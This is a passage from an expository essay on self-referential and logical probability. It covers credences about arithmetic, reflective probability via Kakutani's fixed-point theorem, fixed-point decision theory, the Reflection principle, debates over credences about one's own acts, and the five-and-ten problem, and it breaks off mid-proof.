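| No prime up to 79 divides it | 0.89 |
| 8,051 = 83 × 97 | 0 |

The credence was highest just before it fell to 0, but this doesn't show that the rule was bad. Before trying 11, for example, an agent that knows nothing else about the number gives it a 1/11 chance of being divisible by 11. If it is divisible, the credence falls from 0.49 to 0, and otherwise it rises to about 0.54, so the expected credence after the division is still 0.49. If the agent expected its credence to rise or fall on average, it should already have changed it.

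However, the rule treats divisions by different primes as independent, which is only approximately true. If 83 and 89 had also failed to divide 8,051, it would certainly have been prime, since any composite number of that size has a prime factor below 90, but the rule would have given a probability of only 0.91. Someone who noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7² would have gone straight from 0.11 to 0. Dynamic probability describes all of this well, but it doesn't specify what the agent should think about next or how much a failed attempt should change its probability.

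### Probabilities for every sentence

A more ambitious approach is to assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language at once and let the agent approximate the result. Probability logics provide the framework. *Logic and Probability* describes the simplest of them, in which the sentences are combinations of atomic sentences from a countable set. Arithmetic needs a richer logic because it also has sentences about all numbers.

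*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther, 2013) proved that, in a richer logic, there are probability distributions that agree with deductive logic, allow learning from experience and let an agent confirm general statements. One condition on these distributions, due to Gaifman, is that the probability of "everything has property F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things all have it.

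Suppose "all ravens are black" starts with probability 0.2. Under Gaifman's condition, the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls toward 0.2 as n grows. The probability of the general statement, given n black ravens, is 0.2 divided by that probability, so it rises toward 1, as one would hope of confirmation. In arithmetic the condition is much more restrictive. Every particular calculation already has probability 0 or 1, so statements about all numbers must also have probability 0 or 1, and so must everything built from them. The only distribution that satisfies the condition gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic.

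Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds a distribution using a random process that doesn't have to meet this condition. The process draws sentences at random, favoring shorter ones, and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process, continued forever, produces a theory containing it.

In a toy version, five sentences are equally likely to be drawn: A, not-A, B, not-B and "A and B". If A or "A and B" comes first, A is in the theory, and if not-A comes first, it isn't. If B comes first, A has a 2/3 chance, because two of the three sentences that can still settle it imply A. If not-B comes first, "A and B" is excluded and A has a 1/2 chance. So P(A) = 2/5 + (1/5 × 2/3) + (1/5 × 1/2), or about 0.63. Without "A and B" on the list, P(A) would be 0.5. The probabilities obey the axioms, but they depend on which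 sentences happen to be short in the language.

If the process starts with the axioms of arithmetic, the statement about the digit of π again gets probability 0 or 1. Any intermediate probability has to come from an approximation that hasn't yet derived the relevant contradiction, and the construction doesn't ensure that the approximation will assign 0.1 at any point.

An agent has to approximate, because no program can compute, to arbitrary accuracy, a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic while giving the axioms probability 1.

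1. List all the sentences. Take the first one and its negation. Their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is positive. Compute both until one is clearly above zero, and keep that sentence.
2. Take the next sentence on the list. The probability that it is true along with everything kept so far, plus the probability that its negation is, equals the positive number from the previous step. So again at least one is above zero, and the program can find it.
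3. Continue through the whole list.

The sentences the program keeps never contradict each other or the axioms, because a contradiction has probability 0. For each sentence, the program keeps either it or its negation. The program would therefore have produced a consistent theory that settles every question in arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can do that.

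One could settle for credences that a program computes at each stage and that become coherent only in the limit. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that this also has a drawback. Suppose such an agent's credence approaches 1 for every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical check", which seems a modest requirement for an agent that checks more and more cases. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, since one can check each even number in turn. The agent then ends up giving arbitrarily low credence to some true sentences of a slightly more complicated form.

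A self-referential sentence R illustrates their result: "after every stage, there is a later stage at which the agent's credence in R is below 0.01".

- Suppose R is false. Then from some stage onward the credence in R is never below 0.01.
- That fact is itself a claim that all numbers pass a mechanical check, so the agent's credence in it approaches 1.
- But it implies that R is false. A coherent limit would therefore take the credence in R to 0, and so below 0.01, which is a contradiction.

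So R is true, and the credence in it keeps dropping below 0.01. If the credence converges, its limit is at most 0.01. The same argument works for any smaller positive threshold. The result also applies to logical induction, a later method that doesn't require coherence at each stage and requires only that computationally limited bettors can't exploit the credences without bound.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

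Most of these examples are artificial. A real one comes from matrix multiplication, where experts held opinions about a mathematical statement for decades before a recent theorem settled it. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

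According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, and by 2024 they had methods with an exponent of about 2.371. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and on November 24 it published a proof that no lower exponent is. Checking that result is itself a sizable computation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) records a rebuild of the formal proof that ran 9,517 jobs, after which two separate programs each verified 95,910 declarations.

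Suppose a researcher had a credence of 0.8 that ω is 2, and it turns out not to be. The researcher's Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64, whereas a credence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25 and a credence of 0.2 would have scored 0.04. The researcher scored badly, but one bad score is weak evidence of bad judgment. The researcher's own credence implied a one in five chance of scoring this badly and an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

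Suppose the researcher had spread the remaining 0.2 evenly between 2 and 2.371. The October result ruled out everything above 2.25, which held about a third of that 0.2. Conditionalizing would have raised the credence in 2 from 0.80 to 0.86 and the Brier score to 0.73. Each better method had the same effect because it excluded only rivals to 2, so the researcher would have moved steadily away from the truth while following the standard rule.

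An even spread also gives zero credence to any exact value, including 9/4. A more careful researcher would have reserved some credence for simple fractions, and might have favored 9/4 because a method reached exactly that number. After the October proof, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showed that the kind of argument it used can't go below 9/4, as Maier explains. This gave some further reason for caution, but left open whether other kinds of argument could go lower.

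The standard axioms don't help judge any of these opinions. The value 9/4 follows from principles mathematicians already accepted, so coherence required a credence of 0 in the value 2 in 1969 as much as in 2026. By that standard, credences of 0.8 and 0.01 were both incoherent, whatever the reasons behind them. Hacking's standard permits both, because nobody had yet ruled out the worlds where ω is 2. The researchers disagreed about how much weight to give to decades of falling upper bounds, and neither standard addresses that question. Taste also played a part. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions about an exponent of 2 as coming down to a sense of how the world should be.

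A credence that a statement is true also differs from a credence that it will soon be proved. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. Someone could consistently have thought it fairly likely that ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, was above 2 and very unlikely that anyone would prove it soon.

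Complexity theorists have published few probabilities. The blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) calls the data on problems other than P versus NP "scant". P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The post cites the theorist Ryan Williams, who gave an 80% probability that the answer is no and a 50% probability that NC¹ and TC⁰, two classes of problems that shallow circuits can solve, are different.

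Polls are more common, but they record which answer respondents favor, not how sure they are. Gasarch, in *The Second P =? NP Poll*, found that the share of respondents who thought P and NP differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012. A respondent who was 51% sure and one who was 99% sure would have given the same answer. To find out whether statements that theorists consider 80% likely turn out to be true four times in five, someone would need to collect many such probabilities before the statements are proved or disproved.

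## Assigning a probability to one's own beliefs

An agent's credence in a statement about its own credences can affect whether that statement is true, whereas its credence about a digit of π has no effect on the digit. The forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a simple example, which we can call W: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose the agent is coherent and always knows exactly what its credences are.

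- If its credence in W is 0.29, it is certain that this is below 0.3. It is therefore certain that W is true, and its credence should be 1.
- If its credence is 1, or 0.3, it is certain that this is not below 0.3. W is then false, and its credence should be 0.
- If its credence is 0, that is below 0.3, so its credence should be 1.

Every credence below 0.3 requires a credence of 1, and every other credence requires 0, so no exact credence is stable. The same problem can arise for ordinary claims. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which an insecure boss will promote an employee only if the employee's credence that she'll get the promotion is below 1/2. The employee is bad at hiding her confidence, so "I will get the promotion" poses the same problem for her as W does for the agent.

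Suppose that whenever an agent is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a short proof that this principle, though it concerns only certainty, conflicts with quite minimal assumptions about probability. The proof uses the sentence "the agent is not certain of this sentence".

1. Suppose the agent is certain of L. By the principle, it is certain that it is certain of L.
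2. It also knows that if it is certain of L, then L is false. So it is certain that L is false.
3. A coherent agent can't be certain both of L and of its negation. So it isn't certain of L.
4. But that is just what L amounts to. An agent that can follow this argument has proved L, and so is certain of L after all.

Step 4 works only if the agent accepts that the principle is true of itself. The proof doesn't show whether the principle could be true of an agent that doesn't accept it.

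### What to give up

The argument about W needs a language that can express W, exact self-knowledge and coherence. Philosophers have proposed giving up each of them.

One could arrange languages in levels, so that a sentence can mention only credences in sentences from lower levels. W then belongs to no level. But Campbell-Moore objects in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) that this also rules out ordinary claims such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something", which concerns all of Billy's credences at once. A sentence can also refer to itself by accident. Suppose a candidate, Smith, announces a low credence in everything the next prime minister says today, without knowing that Smith will be the next prime minister. The announcement then applies to itself, and no rule of grammar could have excluded it. Changing the language also wouldn't help the employee,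 because her boss causes her problem.

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it can be rational to give up coherence. The usual accuracy argument for coherence compares credences across all possible worlds. Caie replied that an agent should consider only worlds that could be actual if it adopted those credences. This has a strange result for W under Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Credence in W | Credence in not-W | W is then | Total Brier score |
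|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 2.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | true | 1.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | false | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 1 | false | 0.09 |

The pair of credences in the last row has the best possible score, but it adds up to 1.3. Betting doesn't favor coherence here either. If the agent's credence in W is below 0.3, a ticket on W is bound to pay, so a bookmaker who knows the credence can buy one from the agent, and the agent loses more than 0.70. If the credence is 0.3 or higher, the ticket can't pay, so the bookmaker sells one to the agent, and the agent loses at least 0.30.

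Campbell-Moore accepts that these situations are troublesome but rejects Caie's standard because of its other consequences. W is equivalent to "your credence in W is below 0.3". An agent with a credence of 0.3 in W minimizes its Brier score by giving this equivalent sentence a credence of 0, since it is false. In other cases the standard requires negative credences, and its recommendations depend on how one measures accuracy. In a 2015 reply to Caie (abstract on PhilPeople), Campbell-Moore adds that the standard conflicts with Dutch book considerations and itself leads to failures of self-knowledge. The last point is especially damaging because coherence was supposed to be the obstacle to self-knowledge. Campbell-Moore would instead have the agent use its present credences to calculate the expected accuracy of possible credences, judge them by that, and not bet at its credences in cases like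 W.

The remaining option is to weaken self-knowledge. In her 2015 paper, Campbell-Moore restates the principle using a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that the agent's credence in a claim is at least some number, the agent is certain that this is true. On Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which she builds on, some self-referential sentences are neither true nor false, so the restated principle does not apply to them. Such sentences may have only a range of probabilities. A drawback is that the agent no longer has a credence of 1 in every sentence of the form "A or not-A".

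Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, holds that the agent should suspend judgment about a sentence like W, and also represents this attitude with a set of credences instead of a single number. But one can then write a new sentence about the agent's set of credences that causes the same kind of trouble. Bowen answers that the agent's attitude to the new sentence should be indeterminate, but this allows a further problem sentence about indeterminacy. The series of problem sentences never ends, though each has an answer of the same form.

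### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep coherence and single-number credences with only a tiny loss of self-knowledge. They showed that a sufficiently expressive language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities, although Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem shows that it cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

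Let P(φ) be the agent's actual credence in φ, and let P('φ') be the agent's own expression for that credence, which can appear inside sentences. Their condition is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, if the agent's credence in rain is 0.42, the agent must be certain that this credence is between 0.41 and 0.43, and also that it is between 0.4199 and 0.4201, but the agent needn't be certain that it is exactly 0.42.

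The condition holds in one direction only. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an informal guide, shows that a two-way condition leads to a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "your credence in this sentence is below 1". If the agent's credence in G is below 1, it is certain of this, so its credence in G is 1. If its credence in G is 1, it is certain that its credence is below 1, and by the reverse condition its credence is below 1.

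The proof that some assignment meets the one-way condition uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of an ordinary function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Kakutani's theorem covers functions that return a set of permitted outputs, and a fixed point is then an input that belongs to the set returned for it.

1. Take all coherent assignments of probabilities to the sentences of the language, including those containing the symbol P, that give the background axioms probability 1. The average of any two such assignments is another, so the collection has no gaps. It is also closed under limits.
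2. For each assignment p, list every true statement of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b".
3. Let f(p) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything on p's list. This set is never empty, because one can always interpret the symbol P as p.
4. Check that f has no sudden breaks. If p(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then any assignments that approach p will eventually also give φ a probability between a and b. The corresponding statement is then on their lists too, so anything permitted all the way along is still permitted at the limit.
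5. By Kakutani's theorem, some p belongs to f(p). It gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list, as the condition requires.

Step 4 is where the open intervals matter. A list of exact values would fail this check, because credences of 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on never equal 0.3, although they approach it. For W, the function f works like this:

| Credence in W | Credences that f permits |
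|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 only |
| Exactly 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 only |

In the middle row, the agent is certain that its credence is within any given distance of 0.3, however small, but it isn't certain which side of 0.3 its credence is on. W could therefore be true or false as far as the agent can tell. Since 0.3 is among the credences permitted in this row, it is a fixed point, and it is the only one. The agent has a credence of 0.3 in W, so it assigns probability 0.3 to its credence being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its credence not being below 0.3. It is still certain that its credence is over 0.2999.

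This solution is elegant, and the loss of self-knowledge seems harmless in practice, since nobody needs to know a credence to infinitely many decimal places. But the agent has odd beliefs about the missing precision. It has a credence of 0.3 that its credence in W is below 0.3. If that were so, the gap between its credence and 0.3 would be greater than 1/n for some whole number n, yet for each particular n the agent is certain that the gap is not that large. This violates Gaifman's condition, which ties the probability of a general statement to the probabilities of its instances. According to Campbell-Moore, the construction fails the condition badly, because there is a property that the agent is certain some number has, even though for every n it is certain that no number up to n has it.

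The agent also can't be certain that it meets the reflection condition. If it were certain of both this and its own coherence, it could rule out every credence in W except exactly 0.3, by the same reasoning that produced the table. It would then be certain that its credence isn't below 0.3, and therefore that W is false, so its credence in W would have to be 0 rather than 0.3. A later forum post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that the agent can't give even a small positive probability to its own coherence together with such a condition. This resembles the limit that Löb's theorem places on what a theory can prove about its own soundness.

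The proof also doesn't show how to find the assignment. No program could compute it exactly, because it gives coherent probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic. Logical inductors can be computed, but their beliefs about their own credences become accurate only gradually.

The theorem guarantees at least one consistent assignment, but there may be many. For the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability above 30 per cent", credences of 0, 0.3 and 1 are all fixed points. Neither coherence nor self-knowledge gives an agent with one of these credences a reason to switch to another.

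### Beliefs that make themselves true

Greaves described a case of this kind that involves no special sentences. As Bowen retells it, a man stranded in the Alps can escape only by leaping across a chasm, and he gets a better run-up if he is confident. If his credence that he will make the leap is x, his chance of making it is also x, so every credence matches the chance it produces. In a milder version of the employee's promotion case, her chance of promotion is 1 − x if her credence that she will be promoted is x, so only a credence of 0.5 matches the resulting chance.

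Bowen sets out three views about how confident the leaper should be that he will get across. On the first, any credence is rational because each matches the chance. On the second, only 0 and 1 are rational, because only these are sure to match the truth. On the third, he should have a credence of 1, because that guarantees that he gets across.

The choice is clearer if the chance of success is instead 3x² − 2x³, where x is the leaper's confidence that he will succeed. A fairly confident leaper then does better than he expects, and a doubtful one does worse.

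| Credence x | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 1 | 1 |

A credence x is stable if x = 3x² − 2x³, or equivalently x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so the stable credences are 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected Brier score at a stable credence is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and zero for 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore favors 0 and 1 over 0.5, but a leaper who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer being certain of success and succeeding to being certain of failure and failing.

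In fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, an agent starts with a function instead of a probability distribution. The function takes any credences the agent might adopt and returns the credences that would be appropriate if it adopted them. An ordinary prior is the special case in which the function always returns the same credences. The agent must choose a fixed point, meaning credences that the function returns unchanged, with the highest expected utility of any fixed point. If getting across is worth 1 to the leaper and falling is worth 0, the three stable credences have expected utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, so under FixDT he should be certain of success.

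This is better than believing whatever would be pleasant. The leaper can't adopt a credence of 0.8, because his chance would then be 0.896. If confidence had no effect on his leap, there would be only one fixed point, so utility would not influence what he believed.

A fixed point is guaranteed only if the function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the agent's credence never makes the appropriate credence jump. For W, the function is discontinuous at 0.3, where the appropriate credence jumps from 1 to 0. One can smooth the jump, for example by letting the appropriate credence fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the agent's credence rises from 0.29 to 0.31. The fixed point is then about 0.304. Like the open intervals, the smoothing represents a limit on how precisely the agent knows its own credence.

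The main difficulty with FixDT is learning the function from credence to chance. Suppose the leaper wrongly thinks that his chance of success is half his credence. The only fixed point of that function is 0, so he has no confidence, and he falls. If he survives and tries again, he falls again. Both his mistaken function and the correct one predict every fall, so experience gives him no reason to change his mind. He could learn that a credence of 1 is stable only by trying out a credence that his present beliefs reject.

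Some fixed points are also hard to learn because adjusting credence to match results moves it away from them. A leaper with a credence of 0.51 has a chance of about 0.515, so this adjustment would move him away from 0.5 and toward 1. Fixed points that attract nearby credences are easier to find, but they may be bad ones. For example, a news service might forecast bank runs and frighten depositors so much that there are always 5% more runs than it forecast. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, and it revises its next forecast upward. A forecast of zero would have come true, but each correction moves the service further from zero.

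### Trusting one's later credences

An agent can also have beliefs about what it will believe later. One version of Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, from 1984, requires a current credence to equal the average of the credences the agent might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that gives an event a probability of 0.5 and is about to learn whether it has happened. If the agent's credence in a further claim will be 0.6 after one answer and 0.2 after the other, its credence in that claim should now be 0.4. An agent that expects to conditionalize on what it learns always satisfies the principle, as the agent testing whether 8,051 is prime did at each division.

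Suppose instead that a woman has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. She knows that she will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, but that her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates Reflection. A bookmaker buys a ticket on heads from her today for 0.50. Tomorrow, if her price for such a ticket is still 0.50, the bookmaker sells her two.

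| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She sells one ticket today | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| She buys two tickets tomorrow | no sale | −1.00 |
| She pays out on today's ticket | −1.00 | 0 |
| Net result | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Reflection has convincing counterexamples, even though this Dutch book looks as strong as the ones against incoherent credences. A man at a party has a credence of 0.6 that he could drive home safely, and knows that after four more drinks his credence will be 0.95. He shouldn't raise his credence now. Someone who remembers tonight's dinner perfectly, but expects to have forgotten it in a year, shouldn't start doubting what she ate.

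A bookmaker could still profit from the man at the party by buying a ticket on a safe drive from him now for 0.60 and selling it back to him later for 0.95, so that he loses 0.35 whatever happens. But a bookmaker could do the same to a married couple with credences of 0.6 and 0.95, and their disagreement doesn't make either of them irrational. The man's loss shows that he has good reason to distrust his later self, not that his present credences conflict. Reflection is therefore plausible only for an agent that expects to remember what it knows and to respond sensibly to new evidence.

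The problem for the woman with the coin may instead be that she won't know her own credences. After tails, her credence in heads will be 0.5, but she can't infer from this that the coin landed tails if she also has a credence of 0.5 that she is already certain of heads. Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) that the Dutch book for Reflection works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the agent's credences, and that nothing justifies considering only such bookmakers.

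Zollman and Dorst show that whether the woman is guaranteed a loss depends on the rules of betting. If she has to post her prices, she can look at them too. If she sees a price of 0.50, she can infer that the coin landed tails and lower her credence in heads to 0. She then avoids the loss, but she also stops violating Reflection. If the bookmaker must instead fix all the bets in advance, no set of bets guarantees her a loss, even if she never learns her credences.

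She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and keeping a credence of 0.5, but this would leave her worse off. Suppose someone offers her a bet tomorrow that wins 1.00 on heads and loses 2.00 on tails. With a credence of 0.5, she would always decline. With her actual credences, she will accept after heads and decline after tails, so she gains 1.00 on heads and loses nothing on tails. An agent that can't observe its own credences may therefore do better by violating Reflection. Zollman and Dorst add that such ignorance can last only if the link between credences and actions is unreliable, since otherwise the agent could work out its credences from its actions.

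Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even gross ignorance of one's own beliefs need not lead to a sure loss if one relates beliefs to beliefs about beliefs in the right way. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, by Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein, shows that an agent who just maximizes expected utility may not be safe. In one of their cases, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks each is equally likely. Either way, she treats rain as independent of her credence. Someone offers her two tickets at 0.25 each, and each pays 1.00 if its condition is met.

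| Ticket pays if | Jane's credence in this if she is at 0.6 | Jane's credence in this if she is at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| It rains and she is at 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| It doesn't rain and she is at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If her credence in rain is 0.6, only the first ticket looks worth its price, and it can't pay because her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only the second, which can't pay either. She loses 0.25 in every case, although her credences obey the axioms and the offers never change.

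Isaacs and Levinstein propose that an agent should evaluate acts using its credences conditional on its actual credences, utilities and available acts, whether or not it knows what these are. They call such decision theories "self-confident". An agent that follows one acts, in effect, as if it knew all three. If Jane's credence in rain is 0.6, her conditional credence that it is 0.4 is 0, so she declines the first ticket. Her conditional credence that the second ticket will pay is 0.4, so she buys it, and it pays if the day is dry.

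The obvious objection is that nobody could follow this advice. A self-confident agent would stake its life against a nickel on being in its actual decision situation, even though it may well expect to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theory can't guide such an agent either, because the theory's advice also depends on credences the agent doesn't know. They add that someone building a robot with imperfect self-knowledge would do well to make it self-confident, because it would then win bets it would otherwise lose. This is a good argument about how to design an agent, but it helps Jane less, because she would already have to be disposed to act on credences she can't identify.

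## Assigning a probability to one's own choice

An agent that knows its own credences and utilities can often work out what it is about to do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think an agent should have no credences about which option it will choose while it is still deciding. Spohn proposed this principle of "no probabilities for acts" in 1977, and Levi's slogan for the same view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

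The principle covers only the acts an agent is choosing among now. Spohn accepted that people may say they are unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, but he took this as a prediction about circumstances. On his reading, they don't expect hot weather or an offer of a large sum for wearing shorts.

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's credences about its present acts play no role in choosing between them. The hungry person with the mushroom compares an expected utility of −19.2 for eating it with −1 for going hungry, and a credence of 0.3 that they will eat it changes neither number.

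### The betting argument

Spohn's other argument concerns bets. Suppose act A is worth 10 to an agent and act B is worth 9, so the agent would choose A. Someone then offers it a bet with a net gain of 5 if it chooses B. Choosing B and winning the bet is worth 14, so the agent accepts the bet and chooses B.

The agent will accept any bet on B that gains it more than 1, whatever the odds.

| Price of a ticket on B | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Value of B with the bet | Does the agent buy? |
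|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 9.90 | no |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 14 | yes |
| 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 14 | yes |

An agent that won't pay 10% of the prize for a ticket on a coin toss also won't pay 95%. Here the agent refuses the ticket at the lower price but buys it at the higher one, so no single credence in B fits its betting. Levi argued that such bets push credences to the extremes. An agent that controls whether it does A can pay almost 1.00 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it does A, and then do A to guarantee that it wins.

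Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. Before the offer, the agent thinks it probably won't choose B, and afterward it thinks it probably will. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the argument, because credences and fair prices differ when placing a bet interferes with the event. Rabinowicz adds that the argument would also rule out credences about future acts, which Spohn and Levi accept, since a large enough bet on what the agent will do next week could change what it does.

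These replies defeat the betting argument, but they don't show that credences about acts are useful. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could spend less time thinking about options it is unlikely to choose. Hájek points out that the probability of an outcome given an act is usually defined by dividing by the probability of the act, so the definition fails if the act has no probability. Spohn can avoid this problem by starting with a separate set of probabilities for each act, which doesn't require a credence that the agent will perform it.

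### Being certain of one's choice

Levi has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on bets. Herrmann discusses it at length and accepts a good deal of it.

1. Suppose an agent has credences about its present acts, knows what each is worth to it, and is certain that it will choose a best one.
2. It then has a credence of 0 in every act that is worse than the best.
3. An act with a credence of 0 is not a serious possibility for the agent, so it is not an option.
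4. Every remaining option is therefore a best one, and the rule "choose a best option" excludes nothing.

With A worth 10 and B worth 9, B drops out at step 2, and the rule has no work left to do.

The philosopher James Joyce gave two replies in 2002. First, an agent that is certain of its act once it has finished deliberating need not have been certain earlier. Second, he rejects step 3. An agent certain that it will choose A may still be able to choose B, because its certainty rests on its own decision, which it can change. This requires the agent to believe that deciding on B would cause it to do B. A prisoner who is certain of staying in a locked cell doesn't believe that deciding to leave would cause him to leave. Hájek makes a similar point with the example of someone who is certain of choosing the red wine but is still able to choose the white.

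The first reply does not refute Levi's main claim, which is about the moment when the agent has settled its beliefs, values and options and applies the rule. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi rejected Rabinowicz's criticisms and continued to defend the thesis.

A person can also predict their own action without deciding to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a brain chip that lets neuroscientists control the volunteer's thoughts and behavior. The neuroscientists announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts the walk, but has not decided to go. A decision also gives a person a view of their future, but it is based on reasons for acting instead of evidence about what is likely.

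The two views of the future can conflict. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, which is about how someone deliberating can take account of evidence about what they are likely to do. In one of her examples, a runner considering a marathon has evidence that she might give up even if she decides to run. The runner can have a credence of 0.6 that she will finish, and she can reasonably use it to decide whether to enter. But at the thirtieth kilometer, the chance that she will stop is a poor reason for stopping.

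### Agents that model their own decisions

Spohn later allowed for self-prediction. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it, where a decision is a whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent can include its possible decisions in its model of the world and ask what else they cause.

Spohn's main example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone 10,000 dollars for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. By noon the scanner has given its result, so drinking brings only sickness. Anyone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

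If the person decides only at noon, Spohn agrees that they should not drink. But the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. An early decision to drink would cause both the favorable scan and the drinking, which together are better than no reward and no sickness. So the person should decide to drink, and then drink.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. An opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and the agent can take either the opaque box or both. If the contents are independent of the decision, taking both is always worth 1,000 dollars more. If the decision instead influences the prediction, and the prediction is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 dollars on average, and taking both is worth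 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000 dollars.

This does not mean that agents may always treat their acts as evidence. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, Spohn thinks someone with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, a rational person should neither want to smoke nor do so. The agent's decision causes the harm only in the second case.

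To apply the theory, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It draws a diagram of causes and effects that includes its present and later decisions.
2. It is certain which beliefs and desires it has now.
3. It removes its present decision from the diagram and draws an arrow from the act to each of the decision's other effects, even those that happen before the act.
4. It removes whatever causes of the act remain in the diagram, and with them the act's probability.
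5. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility in the resulting diagram.

In the toxin puzzle, step 3 produces an arrow from drinking at noon to the scan the night before. The arrow means only that one decision causes both, not that the drinking affects the past. After step 4, the agent's later acts still have probabilities, but its present act doesn't. Spohn therefore keeps the original principle for the act being considered now, but allows agents to predict their other acts.

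The theory depends on agents making decisions early and sticking to them. Spohn stipulates that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, but at noon the person can still ask whether to drink, and the theory gives them no new reason to drink. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear of the boxes when it is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that it was committed to taking one box all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it, and admits that this may be the weak part of the account. Spohn also has no general decision rule for agents with several future decisions, and thinks nobody else has one.

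### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may choose the worse of two acts because of what it can prove about its own choice, which is a more serious harm than leaving its decision rule with nothing to decide. Suppose an agent knows its own program and the rules of the situation, and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

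One would expect the agent to take the 10. But let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false.
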